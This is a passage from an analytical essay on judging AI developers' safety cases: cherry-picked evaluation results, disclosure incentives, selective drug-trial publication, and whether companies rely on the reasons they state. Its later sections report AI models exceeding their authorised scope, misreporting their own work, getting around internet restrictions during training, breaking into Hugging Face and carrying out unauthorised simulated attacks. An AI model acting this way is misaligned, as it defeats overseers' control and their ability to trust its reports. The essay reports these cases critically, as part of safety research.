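If the company chooses which passes to report after seeing the results, it can make this report whenever the model passes at least three tests. An unsafe model does so 94.5% of the time, so the report is almost no evidence of safety. If the company reports every pass, its silence about the other seven tests means the model failed them. That is strong evidence that the model is unsafe, because a safe model would hardly ever fail seven out of ten. The stated premises are identical in all three rows.

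Real readers are usually unsure which rule a company followed. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the company picked the three passes afterwards and a 90% chance that it fixed on them in advance. The likelihood ratio is then

(0.9 × 0.729 + 0.1 × 1.000) / (0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.945) ≈ 3.7.

With a 50% chance of picking, the ratio drops to 1.6, so a modest suspicion removes much of the support. This is because an unsafe model seldom passes three tests named in advance but nearly always passes enough tests for the company to pick three. As with the prompts behind a test, the author's motive matters only when the reader has to guess what the company did.

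A report that sounds good can even be evidence against a model's safety. If the company reports every pass, ten passes give a likelihood ratio of 357, nine give 40, eight give 4.4 and seven give 0.49. A reader who hears about seven passes should become less confident that the model is safe, since a safe model would probably have passed more tests.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a user called g stated this more generally. A listener should work out how good a case this arguer could make if the facts were evenly balanced, and move towards the arguer's conclusion only if the actual case is better than that. Yudkowsky added that the listener's confidence should rise while the arguer keeps producing points and fall sharply when he stops, because the listener then knows he had no more.

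Davis (2019) works through a similar case in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, using a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If that person would have reported those three flips however they landed, a listener who began at even odds on which side the coin favours should be 89% sure that it favours heads. If the person reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the listener should be 6% sure.

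Davis is mainly concerned about listeners who are wrong about the rule used to select the evidence. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will still produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, enough for someone to make it look biased towards tails by reporting only those flips. A developer that runs thousands of evaluations can select results in the same way. A listener who knows the selection rule can correct for it, so Davis concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind".

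### When silence gives a company away

A reader who knows nothing about the reporting rule might assume the worst about every test the company doesn't mention. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, this scepticism forces a seller to reveal everything.

If many companies each run the same ten tests, and each can publish its score or stay silent but can't lie, a company that scored ten will publish. Readers then know that every silent company scored nine at most, so a company that scored nine does better by publishing than by being grouped with lower scorers. The same reasoning applies to eight and every score down to one, so only a company that scored zero has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling. Where it happens, readers are right to treat silence as failure, and the likelihood ratio of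 0.00007 is correct for a company that mentions only three passes.

The result depends on several conditions, and AI developers do not meet most of them.

| Condition | Does it hold for AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Readers know that the company has the information. | Often not. Outsiders seldom know which tests a developer ran. |
| The company can't get away with a false statement. | Partly. Some laws punish false statements, but many premises rest on the company's word. |
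| Publishing costs the company nothing. | No. Details can help people build weapons or help rivals copy training methods. |
| Readers know which conclusion the company wants them to reach. | Mostly, though a company may also gain from making its model look dangerously powerful. |
| Readers treat silence as bad news, and the company suffers for it. | Seldom. Most people whom a catastrophe would harm have no say in a release. |

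The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when the first condition fails. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is dangerous and a 60% chance that its developer has run a test that settles the matter. The developer publishes good news and keeps quiet about bad news. If the developer says nothing, the probability that the model is dangerous is

0.5 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4) ≈ 0.71.

Readers aren't certain that the developer ran the test, so a developer that withholds a bad result can look like one that never ran it. If they were certain, silence would prove that the model was dangerous. High publishing costs also make silence weaker evidence of danger.

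Requiring companies to publish whatever they find would not necessarily solve this, because it could give them a reason not to test. Suppose a model has a 0.5 probability of being dangerous before testing, and a regulator blocks a release only when that probability exceeds 0.6. A developer that doesn't test can release the model, while one that tests has a 50% chance of having to publish a result that blocks the release.

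### How strong a real filter was

Measuring selective reporting requires knowing which results authors left out. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records to get that information for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. It compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, involving 12,564 patients, with what appeared in journals. Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application for approval, and must specify in advance how they will collect and analyse the data.

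| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen positive results in 48 of them, or 94%. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. The journals also overstated the drugs' typical benefit over placebo by 32%. Turner and colleagues measured that benefit as an effect size, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The journals overstated the benefit of all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

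In the opinion of Turner and colleagues, eleven trials that the FDA had not judged positive were published as if they were. In each trial, the drug had shown no significant effect on the outcome the company had named beforehand as the most important, and the article highlighted a different, positive result. Two of the articles still reported the original outcome less prominently. The other nine left it out, so a reader could have checked every number in them without discovering the change.

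Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 were negative or questionable, so anyone who knew a trial was missing could infer that its results were almost certainly unfavorable. But a doctor who read only the journals had no list of registered trials and couldn't have known that 23 were missing.

Selective publication changed some conclusions more than others. In the FDA's complete data, the drugs still did better than placebo, with an effect size between 0.27 and 0.35 at 95% confidence. A doctor who relied on the journals would have been right that the drugs worked but would have overestimated how well they worked by about a third. Similarly, a developer's selective reporting could undermine the claim that a model is safe enough without undermining the claim that it is safer than the last one.

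Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies and researchers had failed to submit the missing trials, the journals had rejected them, or both. A doctor could correct for the bias without knowing which. One of the team, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, had named the "file drawer problem" in 1979, after the place where researchers leave their negative results. Sparks (2009), in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which journals print only the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance. The antidepressant literature was far from that extreme, but nobody can say how close AI safety testing is to it without a register like the FDA's.

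### Risk reports or safety cases

One remedy for authors choosing premises to fit a conclusion is to stop asking them to argue for one. Ryan Greenblatt proposed this in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, published in 2025 by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent harm from misaligned AI. Greenblatt wants companies to publish a risk report containing all the significant evidence they have about present and near-future catastrophic risk. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out. He would accept a report that made no specific claim about the level of risk.

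His main argument is that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe are likely to think less clearly about whether it is. Engineers in older industries know this worry as confirmation bias. He thinks the company would press the researchers to make the model look as good as possible, and would very likely go ahead even if they failed to make a good case. He grants that a company can also press people writing a risk report to play down their concerns, but thinks it helps if their stated task is to set out the strongest arguments on both sides.

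He adds that he doesn't expect companies to write safety cases that deal seriously with the risks he worries about most, so readers will have to rely on the general evidence anyway. People also disagree widely about these risks, which makes collected evidence more useful than one side's argument. He also thinks companies' safety policies are too weak and vague for a report on compliance with them to be enough.

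Greenblatt offers no experiment to support the claim about researchers, and writing a safety case might also sharpen their thinking. For example, researchers who must justify "this model is safe in use" may have to consider failures too rare to show up in tests.

He also raises an objection to his own proposal. Developers should bear the burden of proof and shouldn't proceed without a good case for safety, but asking only for a risk report suggests that they don't need such a case. Evidence is likely to be sparse, and companies can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it. It then matters politically whether the public hears that companies can't show their models are safe, which sounds like a reason to pause, or that nobody has compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to go ahead.

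Greenblatt agrees that the burden belongs with developers. But he expects a demand for safety cases to produce bad ones, and he doubts that pointing out their flaws would lead to strong action. He also thinks the demand would make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. He still wants companies to announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety, and he suggests including a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. He thinks outside groups could object when a company can't show that its model is safe, but should perhaps save their loudest campaigning for when risks are high or the evidence of danger is compelling.

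The two sides disagree mainly about the last condition in the table on disclosure. According to the burden-of-proof objection, the public should treat a missing argument as a bad sign, as Grossman and Milgrom's sceptical reader does. Greenblatt replies, in effect, that little would happen to the company if the public did so. He is probably right where nobody can block a release. The objection would be much stronger if a regulator could block releases and did so when safety cases failed. A commenter on *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* similarly wrote that things would look quite different if someone evaluated safety cases and held up research when safety was in doubt.

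A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argued that if researchers would leave extreme dangers out of a safety case, calling the document a risk report wouldn't give them enough incentive to include them. Anthropic's 2025 pilot gives this argument some support, since it was called a risk report but its content was close to that of a safety case.

The commenter's doubt applies to the name, but Greenblatt also proposes a reporting rule. His report would have to contain all the significant evidence, and reviewers with no stake in the company would check whether it did. An author who follows that rule can draw any conclusion without misleading readers about the evidence. Omitting significant evidence can mislead them whichever title the report has.

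### Restoring the weight of a chosen premise

A company that names its tests before running them can raise the likelihood ratio of the same three passes from 1.06 to 5.8. But naming the tests is not enough, as the eleven antidepressant articles show. The company would also have to fix the model version, the prompts, the number of attempts and the pass mark, since it could otherwise change any of these after seeing the results. Publishing the test questions in advance might let them leak into the model's training data. The company could instead give its plan to an outside reviewer, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint that would later prove it hadn't altered the plan.

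A full list of the tests that the company ran is useful even without the results, because it shows how many the company had to choose from. If the company reports three passes and ran only three tests, the ratio is 5.8. The ratio falls to 3.0 if it picked the three passes from four tests, 2.0 if from five, and 1.06 if from ten. The list has to include tests that the company abandoned or ran on earlier versions of the model. METR asked for something similar when it had Anthropic confirm that Anthropic had shared everything essential for judging its model's dangerous abilities.

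Reporting failures can help a company whose model is safe, though companies may expect it to hurt them. In the example, a safe model fails one test in ten on average. A company that reports nine passes and one failure gives readers a likelihood ratio of 40, far better than it could get from three passes named in advance. If a company can't safely publish the details of a failure, it can still say that the failure happened. Greenblatt similarly wants companies to publish a redaction policy and flag any redaction that hides something important to the level of risk. He also wants outside reviewers to comment on whether the redactions remove key evidence.

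Outsiders can get much of the same benefit from a spot check, provided the reviewer has the complete list of tests. If the reviewer draws three of the ten tests at random and the model has passed all three, the ratio is again 5.8, because the results didn't affect which tests the reviewer saw.

The FDA's system combines most of these safeguards. Companies register their trials and methods beforehand, report the results by those methods, and hand over raw data that the agency's statisticians reanalyse. Turner and colleagues think this prevents selective reporting to the FDA, but it did not prevent selective reporting to doctors. For the eight older drugs, the team had to get the FDA's reviews from colleagues who had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. A developer could likewise give a regulator or reviewer a complete record while the public sees only a selection from it.

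These safeguards can't supply the results of tests that nobody ran. Greenblatt's reviewers could ask for more information and say publicly whether they had enough to address each concern, so a company couldn't easily keep quiet about never having tested for some danger. Ideally, he would have outsiders with employee-level access write the report themselves. But he worries that staff would then share less evidence of risk with one another, for fear that it would end up in the report.

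## Reasons offered and reasons relied on

A company's "reasons offered" are those it states in defence of a decision, and its "reasons relied on" are those that actually led it to make the decision. Even readers who had every test result for a model would not know whether the company released it because of those results.

### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are considerations that someone acts on. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and it is also the minister's motivating reason if she introduces the tax because of that fact. But if she is corrupt and introduces the tax because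 it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the effect on obesity still counts in favour of the tax, even though it did not motivate her.

An explanatory reason helps to explain an action, whether or not the person considered it. When Othello kills Desdemona, his motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, which never happened and so cannot count in favour of anything. The fact that he believed she was unfaithful explains the killing.

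The three kinds of reason could all differ when a company releases model M. M's inability to do the dangerous tasks it was tested on counts in favour of the release. The managers might have acted because a rival was about to launch. The full explanation might include a bonus scheme that made them quick to accept good news, although none of them thought of a bonus as a reason to release M.

### Having a justification and believing because of it

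A person can also have good reasons for a belief without holding it for those reasons. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye describes two students who have done exceptionally well in their papers and exams, so both have strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna believes she will get an A because of that evidence. Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. Philosophers say that both students have propositional justification, meaning that a good justification is available to them, but only Anna has doxastic justification, because only she bases her belief on it.

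The basing relation holds between a reason and a belief when a person holds the belief for that reason. It is present in Anna's case and missing in Barry's. The reason can be a poor one. In *Epistemic Reasons II*, Bobby believes he will see an old friend again because he read it in a fortune cookie, and his belief is still based on a reason. Jessie has beliefs caused by a brain lesion, which explains why she has them but is not her reason for holding them.

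Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief rest on a reason. On causal accounts, the reason has to produce or sustain the belief in the right way, but nobody has found an uncontroversial definition of "the right way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia caused that belief, but it is not his evidence for it. On doxastic accounts, a belief rests on a reason if the person thinks the reason is a good one. That seems too permissive, since a cult member might accept his leader's word that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and all those beliefs would then count as resting on it. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional account,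 on which a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or abandon the belief if they lost the reason.

Keith Lehrer's 1971 example of a superstitious lawyer resembles the situation of a company with a good argument and other motives. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone thinks he committed an eighth. The lawyer reads the cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth, and believes them. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that does show the client's innocence. He recognises that it is correct, but it would not have convinced him without the cards, because the murders are so grisly and he so badly wants the killer of all eight victims found.

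Lehrer thought the reasoning could give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, arguing that a man who makes up his mind solely from the cards has no justified belief. Marshall Swain sided with Lehrer because the reasoning would have caused the belief if the cards had not. But all three were arguing about the lawyer's own belief. If he wrote out the reasoning for a jury, the jurors could follow it and be justified in acquitting, regardless of his faith in the cards.

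### A teacher who does not believe her lesson

The jurors can check the lawyer's reasoning for themselves, but Jennifer Lackey's best-known example, from *Learning from Words* (2008), concerns people who have to take a speaker's word. Stella, a devout Christian who teaches nine- and ten-year-olds, believes in creationism. She accepts that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and says her belief rests on faith. She also thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports, so after consulting reliable sources, she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this, but Lackey argues that the pupils who believe her come to know it.

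If Lackey is right, a speaker can pass on knowledge without believing what she says. One reply is that the pupils really learn from the biologists whose work Stella consulted, and that those biologists believed what she taught. That may be true, but the pupils are no worse off, because Stella's statement depended on the evidence, as they needed it to.

The example does not show that insincerity is harmless. Stella would have taught something else if the evidence had supported a different conclusion. A teacher who told pupils whatever the head wanted might say the same sentence on the same day, but her pupils would be right only by luck. In the earlier model of a company reporting that its AI system passed a test, Stella has a low probability of making a false report and the obedient teacher has a high one.

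An engineer who privately fears that M is dangerous can likewise give readers good evidence by reporting the test results accurately. If an executive would believe that M is safe whatever the tests showed, their saying so gives readers almost no evidence, even if they are sincere. Sincerity matters to a reader mainly as an imperfect sign of whether what a speaker says depends on the evidence.

### Whose reasons are the company's?

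Stella has one mind, but a company's staff may put reasons in a safety case that its executives never consider. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leadership could approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. The advisers could argue carefully for a conclusion that the leaders then approved because of a rival's launch date.

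Suppose three directors vote on releasing M. All of them believe that the release adds no unacceptable risk, but for different reasons.

| Director | Reason | Vote now | Vote if the tests prove worthless | Vote if the filters also fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The tests show that M cannot give dangerous help. | Yes | No | No |
| B | The company's filters block every dangerous request. | Yes | Yes | No |
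| C | M can give dangerous help, but so can a model that a rival will release next week. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | | 3–0 | 2–1 | 1–2 |

The company would release M even if the tests proved worthless, so the test results are not necessary to its decision. It would not release M if the filters also failed. Whether the company relied on its safety case therefore has no simple answer, although anyone who knew the three directors' reasons could predict their votes.

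In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), Lackey argues that a group believes something if and only if a significant share of its operative members, meaning those with authority over the matter, believe it and their combined grounds are not substantively incoherent. The three directors fail the second condition, because A thinks M cannot give dangerous help and C thinks it can. On Lackey's account, then, the company does not believe that the release is safe, even though the board voted for it unanimously.

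Margaret Gilbert gave a rival account in *On Social Facts* (1989), in which a group believes something when its members jointly commit to believing it as a body, even if no member believes it personally. On this account, the company believes the safety case if the directors openly agree to stand behind it, and they may rebuke a fellow director who contradicts it in public without warning.

Lackey's main objection concerns lying. She imagines a tobacco company whose directors all believe that smoking causes disease. Because of the money at stake, they agree that the company's position will be that it does not, and the company advertises this position. On Gilbert's account, the company believes its advertisements, so it is hard to see how it could be lying. Lackey thinks the company is obviously lying, and her account implies that it is, because the people in charge do not believe what it advertises.

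Gilbert's account captures the practically important fact that outsiders can hold a company to a position its leaders have publicly adopted. Lackey's is the better guide to what the company will do, because it depends on what its decision-makers really think. But neither account shows which reasons the company relies on, since all three directors could sincerely believe that M is harmless and still release it only for the revenue.

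### Rationalisation

In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman describes rationalisation as a process in which a person acts, then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often comes to hold them. A company can therefore sincerely believe its rationalisation by the time it writes the safety case.

Cushman defends inventing reasons for behavior after the fact, because the habits, instincts and social norms that guide much of what people do often contain useful information that nobody has put into words. Someone who has always avoided a certain street might ask what belief would explain this and conclude that the street is dangerous. The explanation is a fiction, because no such belief produced the habit. But if the habit grew out of bad experiences, the belief is probably true, and the person can now use it to plan a route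 or warn a friend. An engineering team that has always kept models away from a shared log might discover a sound security rule in the same way.

Jake Quilty-Dunn replied that rationalisation is irrational and self-serving, though useful. He argues that people rationalise mostly to relieve the discomfort of having done something that threatens their good opinion of themselves. That would explain why they make excuses for embarrassing actions more often than they invent reasons for harmless habits. Rationalising can protect a person's confidence without producing true beliefs.

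Cushman's defence is only as strong as the process that produced the action. Avoiding the street reflected experience of danger, but a release date that managers chose to beat a rival reflects information about the market. If the managers infer from their decision that M is safe, the decision doesn't support that belief. Their argument for M's safety may still be good, as the superstitious lawyer's was, but readers have to judge the argument itself.

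### Two rules from American administrative law

U.S. courts reviewing government agencies' decisions have had to decide how to treat reasons that an agency gives late or insincerely.

*SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) concerned a utility company whose managers bought its preferred shares while it was being reorganised. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let the managers exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other holders. It based this refusal on earlier court rulings about the duties of managers. The Supreme Court held that those rulings did not forbid the purchases. The SEC's lawyers offered other grounds, drawn from its experience of such reorganisations, but the Court judged the refusal only on the grounds the SEC had given when it acted.

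The SEC took the case back and reached the same result, this time relying on its experience and the purposes of the statute. In 1947, the Court upheld it. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, objecting that the Court was now approving what it had earlier struck down. The two rulings are consistent if the Court was judging the argument for the order, and the second argument was better. They also show the limit of the *Chenery* rule, since an agency that has already made up its mind can comply by writing better reasons.

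*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned whether an official's stated reason was the one he had relied on. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, wanted to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The record showed that he had begun working towards the question about a week after taking office, and it contained no sign that he was thinking about voting rights at the time. His staff had looked for another department that would request the data and eventually persuaded the Justice Department to do so.

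A majority of the Court found that the evidence before Ross could reasonably have supported his decision. A different majority, also led by Chief Justice John Roberts, rejected the decision anyway because the voting-rights explanation appeared contrived. The Court sent the matter back, and the government soon dropped the question. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

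A legal system has reason to want both rules. *Chenery* makes agencies explain their decisions at the time and stops their lawyers from defending a bad decision later with arguments nobody had considered. But this achieves little if officials can state any respectable reason they like, because courts would then review an argument that didn't influence the decision and wouldn't influence the next one. The census ruling covers such cases, though judges keep it narrow. They don't question officials about their thinking without a strong showing of bad faith, and they accept that an official may have further, unstated reasons, since few decisions would survive if courts rejected every one made with mixed motives.

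Neither rule tests whether a claim is true. Even if Ross's explanation was contrived, better citizenship data could still have helped enforce the Voting Rights Act. A reader deciding whether M is safe may use any good argument, including one the company never thought of. But the reader should apply *Chenery*, and judge the case the company actually made, when deciding whether it has met its burden of justifying the release.

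### Tests of reliance

Courts can order officials to hand over documents, but readers of a safety case usually have to infer from a company's public actions which reasons it relied on. They can use the theories of basing to decide what to look for.

| Test | Useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Would the decision have changed if the premise had failed? | The company's response when a similar premise did fail | A second reason may have been enough by itself. |
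| Did the argument come before the decision? | Dated drafts, or criteria published in advance | People can make an early argument and then ignore it, or come to depend on a late one. |
| Did the company revise its decision when the evidence changed? | Delays, withdrawals and new safeguards | Something else may have changed at the same time. |

The encyclopedia entry on basing illustrates the difficulty with second reasons using a table with five legs, one at each corner and one in the middle. If the middle leg could hold the table up alone, the table would stand without the corner legs, but they still help support it. A company with two sufficient reasons for a release may likewise have relied on both, even though it would have gone ahead with either one alone.

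The test of revision applies to the decision more than to the argument. People can properly keep a conclusion while changing their reasons for it. Someone might believe that Pablo Neruda was a great poet because he was a revolutionary, notice that this does not follow, and cite his Nobel Prize instead. But if a company's premises keep failing and it finds a new argument for the same release each time, its decision probably does not depend on those premises.

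### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause developing more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave less careful ones to set the pace, and so make the world less safe.

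The old commitment was never publicly put to its hardest test, so there is no direct evidence of whether Anthropic would have kept it. Under the new policy, if the premise "our safeguards are adequate" fails while a competitor is close behind, that is no longer enough to stop development. Because the policy states this, readers do not need to guess at hidden motives on this point.

The argument about competitors predates the new version of the policy. The 2024 version already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new version at Anthropic, has said that he began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it took effect. This is evidence against the argument being a rushed justification for one particular model. It is weaker evidence about motive in general,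 because Anthropic was under commercial pressure throughout that year.

It is harder to judge whether new evidence prompted the change. Anthropic had competitors when it first promised to pause, and could easily have foreseen the danger of falling behind them. If the argument from competition was equally strong then, it cannot by itself explain why the company changed its policy in 2026. It could explain the change if rivals had come closer or if Anthropic had lost hope that governments would restrain them. A reader would need Anthropic's internal discussions to distinguish these explanations from the simpler one that keeping the promise had begun to look expensive.

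None of this determines whether the argument is good. Greenblatt, who does not work for Anthropic, had argued in January 2025 that a company notably more responsible than its rivals probably should not pause alone, because it could use its position to reduce the risks the others created. The policy change also did not alter the evidence about existing models, and Claude Opus 4.6 did not become more capable of sabotage between 23 and 25 February.

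### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI provided a rarer kind of evidence when a premise about safety failed before a release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes the reasons given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in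 two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not name.

Only weeks before, OpenAI had stated the matching premise in its safety overview for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, which it described as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI released Astra when its comparison with the older model came out well, and held back GPT-6.1 when a comparison came out badly. This is close to the evidence the first test requires, and it suggests that OpenAI had the criterion before it made the decision.

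Much else had changed by late September, which confounds the comparison. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on 20 September another model had got around the restrictions on its internet access during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the second incident did not involve GPT-6.1. Still, a company under such scrutiny would have had reason to avoid another embarrassment even if it cared little about its evaluations. A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product. Mint describes a choice between making the model more persistent, which had reduced its "laziness" on hard tasks, and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions.

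Suppose a company that relied on its safety evaluations would withhold a model with these results 80% of the time, and a company that did not would withhold it 40% of the time because of bad publicity or likely complaints. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a reader who began at even odds should be about 67% confident, after seeing the model withheld, that OpenAI relied on its evaluations. A reader who thinks publicity alone would almost certainly have stopped the release should barely change their estimate.

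The decision had drawbacks for OpenAI, which gave up its October launch and made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference. But the delay was short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after OpenAI had resumed training with internet access cut off. The next day, OpenAI said it had needed more time with GPT-6.1 to meet its safety standards, as Jain had in September.

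Outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 passed the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed, because OpenAI has not said exactly where "the bar" was. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyber capability. A company that rewrites its rules as a model nears a threshold could be loosening them to accommodate the model. But OpenAI also added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, which is some evidence that it was responding to the danger.

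Withdrawing a model already in use would be stronger evidence that a developer relies on its stated reasons than withholding an unreleased one. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Astra was already on sale, and for that kind of test the result counts against OpenAI's premise that it was better at staying within scope.

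### Greenblatt's forecast

In January 2025, Greenblatt made a forecast about AI that can outperform top human experts at almost all intellectual work. If developers built and used such a system within four years, he gave them a less than 20% chance of making high-assurance safety cases for it. By "high-assurance" he meant a thorough argument that, for example, the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime was at most 0.25%. He also thought it unlikely that any developer would refrain from building the system merely because it could not make such a case.

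His reasons for expecting failure concern what the premises could support. A safety case would need to address scheming and show that the model was secure against the most determined operations of the most capable states. He thought no company was likely to achieve that security in four years. Even if the evidence on scheming turned out well, he could imagine lowering his estimate only to about 3%, and other safeguards would have to provide a further twelvefold reduction.

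His prediction that companies would continue anyway is a claim about which reasons they rely on. A pause long enough to solve these problems would probably last many years and destroy a company's position among the leading developers. He therefore expected companies to delay only briefly for safety and to spend at most a moderate share of their resources on it. He conceded that some would stop if their leaders came to think the risk was above 50%.

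The forecast is about systems more capable than those of 2026, so it remains open. Anthropic's policy change fits it well. Greenblatt had noted that many people had the impression the company would pause until it could keep risks acceptably low, and had warned against counting on such a pause. OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 is evidence that a failed premise can delay a release, but a delay of less than two months is also what he expected. The forecast would be less credible if a company accepted a delay of years, or gave up a lasting advantage, because its safety case had failed.

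Greenblatt's forecast is also a reminder that a company can be honest about not relying on a safety case. It could say openly that it cannot show its model to be safe and intends to continue because it thinks stopping would be worse. Readers could then examine that argument, which depends on premises about competitors and governments as well as on tests of the model.

### What non-reliance predicts

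A company's stated premises support its conclusion equally well today whether or not the company relies on them. But if a premise later fails, a company that relied on it is more likely to change course. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that M lacks a dangerous ability, and thinks there is a 20% chance that new evidence will overturn this premise within a year. The reader might expect a company that relies on the premise to withdraw M nine times in ten if that happened, compared with three times in ten for a company that released M for other reasons.

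| | Company relies on the premise | Company does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the premise today | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance that the premise fails within a year | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the company keeps M on sale if it fails | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Chance that the premise fails and M stays on sale | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The safety case is equally good in both columns, but the second company is seven times as likely to keep selling M after the case fails. It also has less reason to look for evidence that would overturn the premise, so outsiders may learn of the failure later, or never. A regulator with the power to withdraw M could make the company's own reasons matter much less.

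Without such a regulator, a company can give people better grounds for expecting it to stop. Greenblatt suggested that a company that meant to pause could clearly explain its policy to the public, or at least to its staff, and ask employees to hold it to what it had said. In January 2025 he said that no company had done this, which he took as some evidence that none would accept a very costly pause.

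## What engineering safety cases show about biased arguments

Outsiders seldom learn what people were thinking when they wrote a safety case. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft, is an exception, because an official inquiry examined the document, the aircraft and the people responsible for both.

### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Helmand province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during in-flight refuelling, run back into a compartment called a dry bay, and ignited on a hot-air duct. He considered a leaking coupling the next most likely source of the fuel. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no automatic system for putting out a fire.

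This danger had built up over decades. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 it added an air-conditioning unit that used the same hot air, and in about 1989 it made in-flight refuelling a permanent feature.

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required military aircraft to have safety cases. BAE Systems, which had inherited the Nimrod's design, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the review's figures, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

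*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* calls the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team later rated H73 "tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

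Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved thought they were documenting something they already knew.

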